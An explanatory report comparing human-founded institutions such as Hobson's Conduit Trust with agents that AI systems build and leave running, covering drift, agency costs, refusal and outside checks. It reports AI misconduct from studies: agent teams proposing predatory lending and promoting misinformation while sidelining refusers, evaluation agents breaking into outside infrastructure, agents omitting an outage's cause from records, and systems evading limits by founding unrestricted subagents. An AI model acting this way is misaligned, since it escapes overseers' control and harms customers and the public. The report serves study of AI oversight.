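# How human-founded institutions differ from agents built by AI systems, and which differences make drift likelier

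## The comparison and what counts as drift

People who want a purpose pursued after they retire or die often found an institution. A charity, company or public agency has staff, money and written rules, and it can carry on without its founder. Many institutions stray from what their founders intended. AI systems can now do something similar, since a system working on a long task may start other AI agents, give them instructions and leave them running. In this report, "founder" means a person or an AI system that sets something up to pursue a purpose without further direction. Engineers, lawyers and writers on AI risk have all used human institutions to predict what such agents will do. How far those predictions hold depends on where the two cases differ.

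### One request, two founders

Suppose a benefactor wants the people of her town to have clean water indefinitely. She can pay for a new water main this year, but pipes corrode and runoff from fields pollutes the river, and she will not live to see most of the repairs. So she puts money into a trust, appoints trustees and writes down what the money is for.

Cambridge has a real case of this. Between 1610 and 1614, a group that included Thomas Hobson, a carrier, built a watercourse to bring fresh water into the city. Hobson set up a trust to maintain it, according to *Hobson's Conduit*, published by Christ's College, Cambridge. The local history site Capturing Cambridge records that he and another benefactor, Samuel Potto, left properties to endow its upkeep. The trust still operates, and the Charity Commission's *Hobson's Conduit Trust* entry lists nine unpaid trustees and spending of £129,841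 in the year to March 2025.

An AI system given the benefactor's request faces the same difficulty in another form, because its session ends and it can work from only a limited amount of text. Steps taken today would not do the job well on their own, so a sensible plan includes a monitoring and repair agent that reads the sensors every hour, flags a rise in bacteria and books a contractor.

The request and the plan are both harmless, but the plan illustrates what philosophers call instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes this as the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final ones. Staying in existence is the usual example. Philosophers dispute whether this idea can support predictions that AI systems will seek power. The water plan depends only on a modest version of it, that a task without an end date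 goes better if something keeps working on it.

### Three kinds of built agent

A built agent is an AI agent that another AI system sets running by writing a program, prompting an existing model or training a new one. The method determines where the founder's purpose is stored and what can later happen to it.

The simplest case is an ordinary program. The founding system writes code that compares each sensor reading with a table of limits and sends a work order when a reading is too high. *Compiled AI* (2026) defines this approach as one in which the language model runs once, to generate the code. Static code then directs the work, and any later call to a model is confined to a narrow tool with a fixed format. Every program must pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before use. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model plays no further part once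 the program exists and no repair loop runs if execution fails.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) treats agency as a matter of degree. The more information a device must process to get its result, the more it resembles an agent. In his example, an AI system must sleep while a simple robot fetches a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors. A robot that opens a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens for an announcement of the right door succeeds every time. A program that reads sensors and orders repairs is low on that scale, but not at the bottom.

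The second method is to prompt an existing model. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes such an agent as four parts: an instruction, a working context, a set of tools and an underlying model. Context is the text a language model is given when it acts, including its instructions and the record of earlier steps. For the town's water, the founding system would write "keep the supply safe to drink" into the context, add the maintenance history, and connect the sensor feed and the contractors' booking system. The purpose is then written in ordinary language, and the model reads it again each time it acts, alongside a growing record.

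*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this kind of founding. It put twelve models in charge of 41 office-style scenarios that no model could finish alone. Each model had to create sub-agents (built agents that receive one part of a larger task) and choose each one's prompt, model, tools and the files it could open. Whichever model was in charge, its sub-agents opened on average less than half of the files they had permission to open (49.2% at best). A built agent is therefore likely to start with more access than its job requires.

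A trained successor is a new model whose training an earlier model wholly or partly designed and ran. Its purpose is in its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, and nobody can read it there as they would read a prompt. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a raw base model with four billion parameters, public data and a node of eight graphics processors each, but no research advice. In 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, the agents raised the model's score on a set of six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The vendor's finished version scores 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the vendor's scored 47.9.

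The new model was far too small to replace the agents that trained it, so this is succession only in a limited sense. The case still matters for fidelity because the agents caught problems with the format, length and difficulty of the training data but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Wrong answers in the data can give a trained successor a flaw that doesn't appear in any instruction.

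In practice the kinds mix. A trained successor still receives a prompt when someone puts it to work, and a prompted model may write a program to do the hourly checks.

### Misspecification, drift and correction

Suppose the benefactor's deed requires the trustees to keep the water leaving the treatment works within the legal limits. She wanted people to drink clean water, but she did not know that the old pipes under the streets shed lead. The trustees follow the deed exactly for thirty years. In all that time, the water is excellent when it leaves the works but picks up lead before it reaches people's kitchens.

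This is misspecification, a gap that existed from the start between what the founder wanted and what was written down. The same would be true if an AI system had written the same sentence into its monitoring agent's prompt, and each agent had passed it word for word to its replacement, through a hundred replacements. The hundredth agent would be misspecified but would not have drifted, because it would have the same wrong instruction as the first.

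An institution or agent drifts when the gap between its founder's purpose and what it does grows after the start. The trust drifts if its trustees start spending the income on a handsome head office and test the water less often. The monitoring agent drifts if, after months of complaints about repair costs accumulate in its record, it starts to treat a low repair bill as the aim.

Drift is defined here as a gap, and that gap can grow while conduct stays the same. Hobson's trust may be an example, depending on what he wanted. The conduit gave townspeople much-needed clean drinking water, according to Historic England's *Where Does the Term 'Hobson's Choice' Come From?*, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document Hobson's Conduit Trust* gives the charity's object as the maintenance of Hobson's Brook. The brook is now a protected monument and no longer supplies the town. The trust still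 serves Hobson's purpose if he cared about the watercourse, but not if he cared about what people drank, even though no trustee did anything wrong.

Experimenters also have to tell a bad start from a later change. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of a fund manager with one assigned goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and then sent them news and emails that pushed them towards profit. Their main drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The score rightly excludes the 20% that was missing even without pressure, because that shortfall was there from the start.

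Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation with newer models and a simpler score. The score runs from 0, when the whole budget is in stocks that serve the assigned goal, to 1, when it is all in stocks that work against it. Under adversarial pressure alone, every model they tested except GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker one, showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations over 30 steps. But the score has no baseline to subtract, so it also picks up misspecification. In one comparison, the models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had mismanaged. When the prompt did not state that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini kept some of the old shares and appeared to have drifted. When the prompt did state this, it followed the goal consistently. Most other models changed little, so a vague prompt explains only part of the scores.

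Correction means detecting a gap and narrowing it, from inside or outside. It can come from a trustee who objects to the new head office, a health inspector, or a test in the monitoring agent's code that halts the agent when two sensors disagree. The source of the gap affects which of these will work. An auditor who compares the trust's accounts with its deed can find the head office but not the lead, because the trustees followed the deed. To find the lead, someone has to test a kitchen tap and ask what the deed was meant to achieve.

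### Who uses the comparison, and for what

Much recent use of the comparison is practical. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare a for-profit organization with a system of AI agents feature by feature. A user or provider sets the agents' goals, as management does in a firm, and a reward function shapes their incentives, as a contract does. They want to use organization science to make agents more reliable. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, is more guarded and calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". The agents divide work and hand it over as a firm does, but they are held together by prompts, memory and permissions rather than by motivation, trust and moral accountability. They can also be copied and reset with few social consequences.

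Lawyers use the comparison differently. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for groups of AI agents, so that courts can identify something to hold liable. It likens the agent that first controls such a body to a founder choosing cofounders, with strong reasons to give broad permissions only to agents whose aims it trusts. Xiong and colleagues found that models granted overly broad file permissions, which suggests that current models are not yet this careful, although the models had no reason in that benchmark to distrust their sub-agents.

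Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, also found direct experimental evidence that organizing agents changes how they behave. They ran 12 consultancy and software tasks in which the profitable answer conflicted with the ethical one. Teams of agents met the business goals better than a single agent built on the same model, but followed the developer's published rules of behavior less closely. Single agents refused more tasks outright, but most of the gap remained after the experimenters removed the refusals. The study compares two arrangements rather than following one over time, so it shows a loss of fidelity but not drift.

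The comparison is older and more contentious in the debate about AI risk. In "Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?", Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues against the view that society controls corporations well enough and can learn from this how to control AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to reason across the whole range of human tasks.) Miles accepts that corporations are more or less agents, and that they can divide up work to do things no individual could, such as designing a rocket. But a company can only adopt ideas that its decision-makers recognize as good, and it cannot react faster than the people in it. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies. An AI system need not have either limit, so on his account society's control of corporations is weak evidence that it could control AI.

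Katja Grace uses the comparison to challenge the case for AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she restates the usual argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, it is hard to give them goals that match human ones, and they gather power and resources more easily than individuals do. By the same logic, they should take the future out of human hands, but few people believe they will. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough, and answers that the argument about AI must then include those conditions explicitly. That demand is fair, and it shifts the dispute to the differences between corporations and AI systems. One response, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects to her test case, arguing that governments are the most powerful human organizations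 and so should pose the largest risks.

In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong points out that restricting an AI system achieves little if it can found another system without the restriction. A limit on computing time does not bind a separate agent that the system creates within the limit, and an off switch does little once other agents are carrying out the task. He asks in passing whether a corporation would count as a subagent, but finds no definition that settles the question. In the water example, a town council might cap the founding system's spending and reserve the right to stop it. If the monitoring agent's instructions include neither condition, the council loses both protections on the first day, through misspecification rather than drift.

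The longest list of differences comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He grants that corporations outperform individuals on work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner, but he thinks a large company would play Go little better than its best player. Corporations also rarely try to improve their own thinking, their directors face personal penalties for breaking the law, and even a tobacco company consists of people who would refuse to see humanity destroyed. He contrasts corporations with the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips. It could improve its own algorithms, think much faster in sequence, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could also enlarge a single mind, whereas a company must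 hire more people and get them to talk to one another. It might build up a decisive lead over rival projects, make up for a lack of material resources, use tactics no human has thought of, and act before anyone could respond. It would also be motivated to remove all opposition. Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy for either side to argue from corporations to superintelligences when such differences matter to the question.

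Nearly everything on this list concerns power, meaning what a superintelligence could do that a corporation could not, and who could stop it. Power is separate from fidelity to a founder. For example, a paperclip maximizer built to run a factory would be an enormously powerful agent with a misspecified goal, but it would not have drifted.

Some of Yudkowsky's items are relevant to fidelity, as are several other differences. Institutions depend on staff with values of their own, which is one source of what economists call agency cost, the loss an owner bears because those who act for her have other aims or other information. Institutions also face outside pressure from law, markets and rivals. A charter is an incomplete contract that people must interpret when something unforeseen happens, whereas a computer executes program code as written. An institution's purpose passes from one generation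 of people to the next, while built agents pass theirs on through prompts, summaries and training runs. Software allows exact copies and resets. Some agents may be able to reproduce without anyone's decision, which would allow selection, a change in a population because some variants leave more copies than others. Built agents can also act much faster than the people who might correct them.

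## Staff with values of their own

Unlike a monitoring agent, a trust employs people. The trustees, the engineer and the bookkeeper who look after the town's water have bills to pay, careers to think of and views about right and wrong. These can lead the trust away from the benefactor's purpose, but they can also keep it from straying far. An AI system that builds agents instead of hiring staff loses both effects, unless training has replaced them.

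### What it costs to act through other people

In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave economists their standard account of the pull. They called the person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it the agent, a usage older than AI agents. TheoryHub's *agency costs* summarizes their definition of agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and the residual loss from their differing interests.

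Suppose the benefactor hires a manager while she is still alive. She pays an auditor £5,000 a year to check his accounts, which is monitoring. To reassure her, he pays £1,000 for a policy that repays the trust if he steals, which is bonding. He still favors a contractor who takes him to lunch, so the trust overpays for repairs by £4,000 a year, which is the residual loss. The agency cost is the sum of the three, £10,000. A second auditor might catch the overpayment, but she is better off without one who charges £6,000. Some loss therefore remains even when everyone acts sensibly.

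Jensen and Meckling analysed what happens when a founder sells part of her company. While she owns all of it, every pound she spends on a nicer office makes her a pound poorer. If she sells 40% of the shares, that pound costs her only 60p, so she will spend it on comforts worth as little as 60p to her. Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the loss. The manager of a charity owns no shares, so a nicer office costs him nothing, and the charity has no investors who would pay less because of it.

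Agency cost amounts to drift only if it grows over time. If the manager overpays the contractor by £4,000 every year, the gap is real but constant. It starts to grow when monitoring weakens, for example because the benefactor has died and the new trustees, who never met her, don't read the auditor's letters.

### When the organization becomes the purpose

Sociologists describe a deeper change called goal displacement, in which an organization's means gradually replace its ends. Robert Michels found it in the socialist parties of his time, above all the German Social Democrats, and set out the argument in *Political Parties* (1911). A mass party needs full-time officials. They acquire skills that ordinary members lack, control the party's newspapers and funds, and depend on the party for their income and standing. A bold move might advance the cause, but it might also get the party banned,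 so the officials grow cautious and the party's survival becomes their goal.

Robert Merton described another route in his essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940). A public office trains its staff to follow rules exactly, because the public needs them to be predictable. The habit then outlasts the reasons for the rules, and officials apply a rule even where it defeats its purpose. Merton thought that pensions and promotion by seniority strengthened the habit, but it comes from training. Michels's officials have something to lose if the party takes risks, whereas Merton's could form the habit even if they were entirely selfless. This difference matters a good deal for built agents, because they have had a great deal of training but have no pensions.

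The best-known case is the American charity now called the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been diagnosed with polio, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1955 a large trial showed that Salk's vaccine worked, which meant the foundation might soon have nothing left to do. David Sills studied its local volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957) and expected the foundation to find a new cause, because the volunteers valued the organization and its way of working as well as the fight against polio. The foundation took up birth defects in 1958.

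As with Hobson's trust, whether this was drift depends on what the founder wanted. If Roosevelt wanted an end to polio, the foundation had succeeded and then moved on. If he wanted ordinary people to pay for research into diseases that disable children, it was still doing what he had asked. Either way, the people Sills studied were unpaid and had become attached to an organization that worked, so wages can't be the whole explanation.

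A monitoring agent has no such attachment in any ordinary sense. If the town closed its treatment works and bought water from a neighbor, the agent would have no colleagues to keep together and no skills going to waste. It might still carry on because its prompt was to keep the supply safe and included no condition for stopping, which would be misspecification. A more worrying reason would be instrumental convergence, where an agent with a long-term goal might keep itself running because that seemed necessary for its task. Michels's officials, by contrast, kept their party alive because they needed it themselves.

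### Refusal, and why institutions need people

Suppose the trustees run short of money and tell their engineer to write up water tests that she never ran. If she refuses, there are no false records unless somebody else writes them. If she resigns, the trust has to find another engineer and explain why the last one left. She can also go to the health inspector. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows Jubb in defining whistleblowing as the disclosure of wrongdoing, by someone with privileged access to an organization's information, to an outside body that could put it right. Because the disclosure breaks a duty of secrecy, the paper treats it as a kind of rule-breaking that can serve the public.

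The engineer also lives in the town and drinks the water. If the old pipes are shedding lead, she may find out at her own kitchen tap, even though the deed tells her to test only at the treatment works. Human staff can notice a misspecification that they would miss if they only followed the deed.

She has power over the trustees because they need her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to whole societies. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they can't run without human work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second, unnoticed cause may matter more. About 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labor for over a century. States have paid for schools and widened political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government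 that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to its citizens.

The argument continues that if AI systems do the work, that need disappears, along with the incentive to look after people. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because firms and governments that insist on human staff would lose ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would appeal to governments partly because, if successfully controlled, they would not take bribes, build power bases of their own or defy authority out of personal conviction. The first two of these are agency costs, and the third is the engineer's refusal. A government that replaces its staff to end bribery therefore also loses the officials who might refuse out of conviction.

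Oil states are the closest test of this argument, but only a partial one, because even they staff their armies and ministries with people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume unhindered technical progress, which is unlikely because society affects how technology develops. This objection has some force against a forecast for the whole world, but less against the narrower point that a founder can staff one organization with agents today and lose the restraint that human employees would have supplied.

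Soldiers are the clearest case. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to one person could end that dependence. In August 1991, officers of a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Soldiers refuse such orders out of fear as well as conscience, since those who join a losing coup may go to prison. An article about "AI henchmen" in Lawfare, a law and national security site, explains that American soldiers have a legal duty to refuse an order to assassinate a president's rival, and that the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to take the duty seriously. An AI agent has no innate fear of punishment. *Law-Following AI* similarly concludes that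 AI agents working for the government may follow unlawful orders more readily than human civil servants would, unless developers design them to obey the law.

Whether refusals stop a plan depends heavily on whether the refusers can be replaced. If a plan needs fifty people and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty go along is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Even fairly obedient staff can stop a plan when every one of them is needed. If instead any one of five agents could do the job alone, and each independently refuses 90% of the time, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59%. The job then gets done in 41% of cases, compared with 10% for a single agent. Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch one another and copies of one model will often refuse together, which would bring the 41% closer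 to 10%. But where the organizer can replace those who refuse, adding more conscientious members does not make the group more likely to refuse.

Staff restrain an institution according to their own values, which may not be the founder's. An engineer will probably refuse to fake safety tests but probably won't resign over an expensive head office, so staff are better at preventing gross abuses than drift that they find comfortable. They can also resist the founder when they decide that what she asked for was wrong.

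### What a built agent has instead

Each part of Jensen and Meckling's sum changes when the agent is software. Monitoring becomes easier in one respect, because a founder can log everything a built agent reads and writes, which no employer could do to an engineer. But somebody must read the logs, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labor may be too fast, large in scale and complex for people to oversee closely. Bonding mostly disappears, because a manager can put his savings or reputation at risk and a built agent has neither. The founder can limit the agent's permissions, but that restriction isn't a pledge by the agent.

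The residual loss changes most. An AI agent doesn't have a human employee's bodily needs, but it does have dispositions from training, such as a readiness to help, a habit of keeping to the role in its prompt and a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer put them there, and the founder mostly has to accept them. Slavkovik and colleagues observe that an artificial agent has at least two masters. Its producer can inspect and modify its inner workings, while its user can at most adjust its behavior from outside. An AI system that founds an institution is in roughly the user's position. It can write the monitoring agent's prompt, but unless it trains a successor, it can't choose the dispositions that the agent gets from training.

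These dispositions could in principle serve as a conscience. They could also produce the kind of displacement Merton described, since he thought careful training in following instructions made officials cling to rules. The best evidence so far on which of these happens comes from putting well-behaved models into organizations.

### A consultancy and a software team made of AI agents

Shen and colleagues ran their 12 tasks mainly on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025. Ten tasks went to a simulated consultancy, and each was modeled on a real American enforcement action, such as the $335 million settlement that the lender Countrywide paid over discriminatory loans. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. Seven AI graders from different providers then gave each proposal two scores from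 1 to 7, one for its value to the client and one for its ethics. The ethics standard came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for the model. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coding agents wrote software, and the researchers could measure the results directly.

In one consultancy task, a bank asked for more profit from consumer loans. It had noticed that its most profitable customers were poor or from minority groups and often refinanced or paid late fees. A single agent called this predatory and proposed a program to improve customers' financial health. A team built on the same model proposed finding districts where households earned under $45,000 and sending borrowers automatic refinancing offers. It also suggested keeping paperwork that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. Shen and colleagues give the single agent 0.1 for business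 and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Across the ten consultancy scenarios, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. Shen and colleagues report a gap of 2.27 points when refusals are excluded, so refusals, which receive very high ethics marks, accounted for about 22% of the difference.

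The emails show how the rest came about. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did those jobs without considering the whole request. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their messages. When an agent refused to take part, its colleagues stopped emailing it and sent their work to those who were still contributing, so the proposal was left to a director who was less likely to refuse. Even agents that saw the problem tended to help one another, adding a caveat to a bad idea and letting it through. Agents in the simulated consultancy could easily work around a colleague that refused because nothing depended on it, whereas the soldiers in 1991 were harder to work around.

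The software tasks went wrong even without any agent being sidelined. One asked for a system that recommends news articles, attracts as many views as possible and keeps misinformation below 5% of the top 50. In one run, a team's documentation promised to minimize misinformation, but its ranking code gave misleading articles a higher priority. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% for a single agent, and the team's list drew 4.1 million views, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million. In another run, a coding agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximized it and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. In the other software task, on treating sepsis, the teams found the cheapest policies, but those policies missed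 the most cases.

Because AI graders had scored the consultancy proposals, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of them. The raters did not know which proposals came from teams, and their instructions were to judge what a proposal would do and give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The exact figures are rough, since only one person rated each proposal and none of the raters was an ethicist, but the gap is clearly not just a product of AI grading.

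The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1, the ethics penalty for working in a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks (on the 0 to 1 scale) and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. It did not fall significantly on the news task, where the newer model improved single agents and teams by about the same amount. A few Opus 4.5 teams still produced very unethical proposals in two of the consultancy scenarios. Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, behaved much like Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini worked poorly in teams, partly because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra training for agent work, because Anthropic tested that model specifically for safety in such tasks, but did not establish this.

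The experimenters sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, in flat groups or around central hubs, and found that structure made little difference to ethics. The share of agents whose prompts did not tell them to ignore ethics did matter, and a few agents with bad prompts lowered the ethics of a team without a matching gain for the client. Review by colleagues also failed. Agents assigned to check code tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Shen and colleagues leave dedicated monitors and organization-wide constraints for later work.

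Whether these teams were unfaithful depends on who counts as the founder. The bank asked for profit, so the team that gave it a profitable plan served the bank better than the agent that refused, but served Anthropic's purposes worse. In the news task, the client had asked to keep misinformation low, so a team that promoted it failed its own client. The news task is therefore better evidence about faithfulness to founders, and in that task the gap remained with the newer model.

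### Giving agents a duty to object

If nobody has to listen to an objector, the obvious remedy is to require someone to. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch how this might work for an agent that discovers wrongdoing by the company that produced it. The agent may report only through authorized channels, it must have had legitimate access to the information, and the evidence must not contradict the claim. Reports go first to the company's own compliance office. If that fails or the matter is urgent, they can go to an independent auditor or a regulator. A pseudonym hides the agent's identity, and investigators who look it up leave a record.

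This design deals well with leaks and malicious reports, which are real dangers because a channel that carries secrets attracts thieves. It fits agents built by AI systems less well. A founder with a team of sub-agents needs agents that report on other agents, but Slavkovik and colleagues say little about this case, which they consider the hardest to argue. The protection against retaliation is also weaker than it looks. A pseudonym can save an engineer's job, but a producer can still train the next version of a model to report less.

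Getting a model to object is probably easier than getting anyone to act on the objection. Slavkovik and colleagues describe WhistleBench, a set of tests by Agrawal and colleagues that measures how likely a model is to report something outside the conversation without being told to. Such tests cannot show whether anyone acts on the report. In the consultancy, several agents objected and the proposals went out anyway. Renascence's *Deepmind put 100 AI agents in a room* reports that whistleblowing agents in a simulated mathematics conference protested but could not enforce the rules.

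Rohit Krishnan, a writer who runs simulations of AI organizations, considers whistleblowing and "civic reminders" as ways to control agents. His *How to control an agent swarm* (2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, left one another messages in a shared software store and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed many of the usual guardrails for the test. It later found that restoring the normal ChatGPT setup and system prompt made the agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. Instructions can evidently change agents' behavior a great deal. But Krishnan points out that we cannot tell from the guardrails whether the agents still wanted to break in, and he describes the models as gullible and liable to mislead one another. If agents are that easily persuaded, other agents could probably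 talk them out of reporting a break-in.

A duty to object would therefore need to have force even when other agents ignore the objection. In the water system, the agent that checks the samples could have the power to freeze payments to contractors until a named council officer replies. The other agents could stop writing to it, but they could not get a repair paid for during a freeze. This would let the sampling agent halt the work, as the engineer could by default when she stopped working.

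An agent that can object will also raise false alarms. If it checks the water every hour, it makes 8,760 checks a year. If it objects wrongly to 1% of them, the council officer will get about 88 false alarms, and may well stop reading them carefully. A human engineer who risks her job by speaking up has good reason to be sure first. An agent risks nothing, so the founder has to set how sure it must be before it objects, and a wrong threshold is one more misspecification.

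### Does no selfish staff mean no drift?

The example of Merton's officials suggests that self-interest among staff is not the only cause of drift in institutions, so built agents may drift even if they have no self-interest. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an earlier experiment on Krishnan's blog, Strange Loop Canon, shows a similar failure among AI agents.

The experiment simulated a service company with five agents, responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. A hospital client had suffered an outage long enough to entitle it to a credit and a review. The finance agent wrote a note that mentioned the timing of a release but left out the decision to put an approval on hold. The engineering agent built on that note and also left out the decision, and the operations agent then updated the work order to match. By the sixth round, the company's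 records omitted the cause of the outage, and its billing system had stopped timing it. All five agents had received decisive evidence in about the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without changing their account. Pressure from the simulated leadership did not change the outcome.

None of these agents stood to gain anything, and the gap grew over the rounds, so this was drift and not only a bad start. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift. The experiment does not show how common the problem is, because the setup took several attempts to produce it. In the attempts that did not produce drift, the agents stayed accurate when they all worked from one shared document, saw the raw evidence early, or were prompted to revise stale explanations. Strange Loop Canon attributes the drift to agents keeping to their job descriptions and not taking initiative, which is close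 to what Merton wrote about officials in 1940.

Other work, without the office setting, supports the same conclusion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinions spread and found that individually well-aligned agents can settle into stable misaligned states by conforming to one another. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can strengthen the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn what each model prefers alone, depending on the size of the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that a group of agents does not necessarily share the safety properties of its members. A founder who tests one copy of a model and then deploys fifty has therefore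 not tested how the fifty behave together.

The premise about selves is also weaker than it sounds. An agent rewarded in training for high scores may pursue the score at the expense of the task, as Krishnan thinks OpenAI's agents did. To a founder, this looks much the same as a manager pursuing other interests, even though it isn't greed.

Replacing staff with built agents removes a well-documented cause of slow drift, the wages and careers that Michels blamed. It leaves Merton's cause in place and weakens the restraint that comes from needing people who might refuse. Drift from this source should be less likely in a single agent that holds the whole task than in a human institution, because the agent has no career to protect and nobody else carries on if it refuses. Drift looks more likely in a team of agents with separate roles, because each agent sees only part of the purpose and the others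 can ignore any that object.

The conclusion about teams would reverse if the agents worked from a shared record, if an objection could halt the work, or if training closed the gap between teams and single agents on every kind of task. Training nearly closed it on two of the three kinds that Shen and colleagues tried with Opus 4.5. The conclusion about single agents would reverse if training had given the agent aims of its own, because it would be the only member of staff, with no one else inside to refuse.

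## Law, markets and rivals as outside checks

When nobody inside an institution objects, people outside it may still step in. The trust that manages the town's water answers to a charity regulator, a health inspector and the courts, and it depends on contractors who expect payment. Outside pressure corrects some drift but also causes some. It reaches a built agent mainly through the agent's owner, so its effect depends largely on whether a court can find the owner and whether the owner has anything to lose.

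### How the checks reach an institution

Company law constrains a company from its founding. As *Law-Following AI* points out, American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law. In some cases a court can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay for what the company did. Directors who deliberately cause a company to break the law breach their duty to it. They must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the company, and some offenses can disqualify a person from running a company again.

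These rules mostly protect outsiders. The trustees' handsome head office breaks no criminal law, so only someone who enforces the deed will object. The benefactor is dead, so enforcing the deed falls largely to a public authority, which in England is mainly the Charity Commission. In Delaware, where many American organizations incorporate, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit.

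Markets check companies through money. A company that can't pay its debts goes bankrupt, customers can take their business elsewhere, and good staff can leave. A charity with an endowment is less exposed to these pressures because it receives income whether or not anyone likes its work.

Rivals also check an institution if they are about as strong as it is. A competitor can underbid a lax water company, hire its unhappy engineers or report it to the regulator. The company can't easily outmaneuver its competitors, because their staff are as clever as its own and work at the same speed.

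### When a fine deters

The usual economic account of deterrence compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty. If the gain is g, the chance of getting caught is p and the sanction is s, a rule-breaker who cares only about average outcomes will hold back when

p × s > g.

Suppose a water company can save £1 million by skipping treatment steps, and inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it. With a £10 million fine, the expected loss is £2 million, which is more than the company would save. Any fine above £5 million would make skipping the steps unprofitable on average.

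If an entity with assets of £100,000 does the same work, a court can still fine it £10 million but can collect only £100,000, so the expected loss is £20,000 however large the fine. If the £1 million is still in the entity's account when the court acts, the court can take that too. The expected loss then rises to £220,000, which is still far below the gain. Inspectors would have to catch the entity about 91% of the time to deter it.

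A party that can't pay what a court orders is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled how this changes behavior. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In the model, a person who is indifferent to risk takes up a dangerous activity when its benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times his own assets. Because he leaves out any harm beyond his assets, he takes up too many dangerous activities.

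A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care. Suppose an accident at the treatment works would cost the town £5 million, and £20,000 of precautions would cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.1%. The precautions prevent expected harm of £45,000, so a company that had to pay in full would buy them. An entity with £100,000 can lose no more than that, so the precautions would reduce its expected loss by only £900 and it would not buy them. The problem is milder where the law makes only careless parties pay, because a party that takes proper care then owes nothing.

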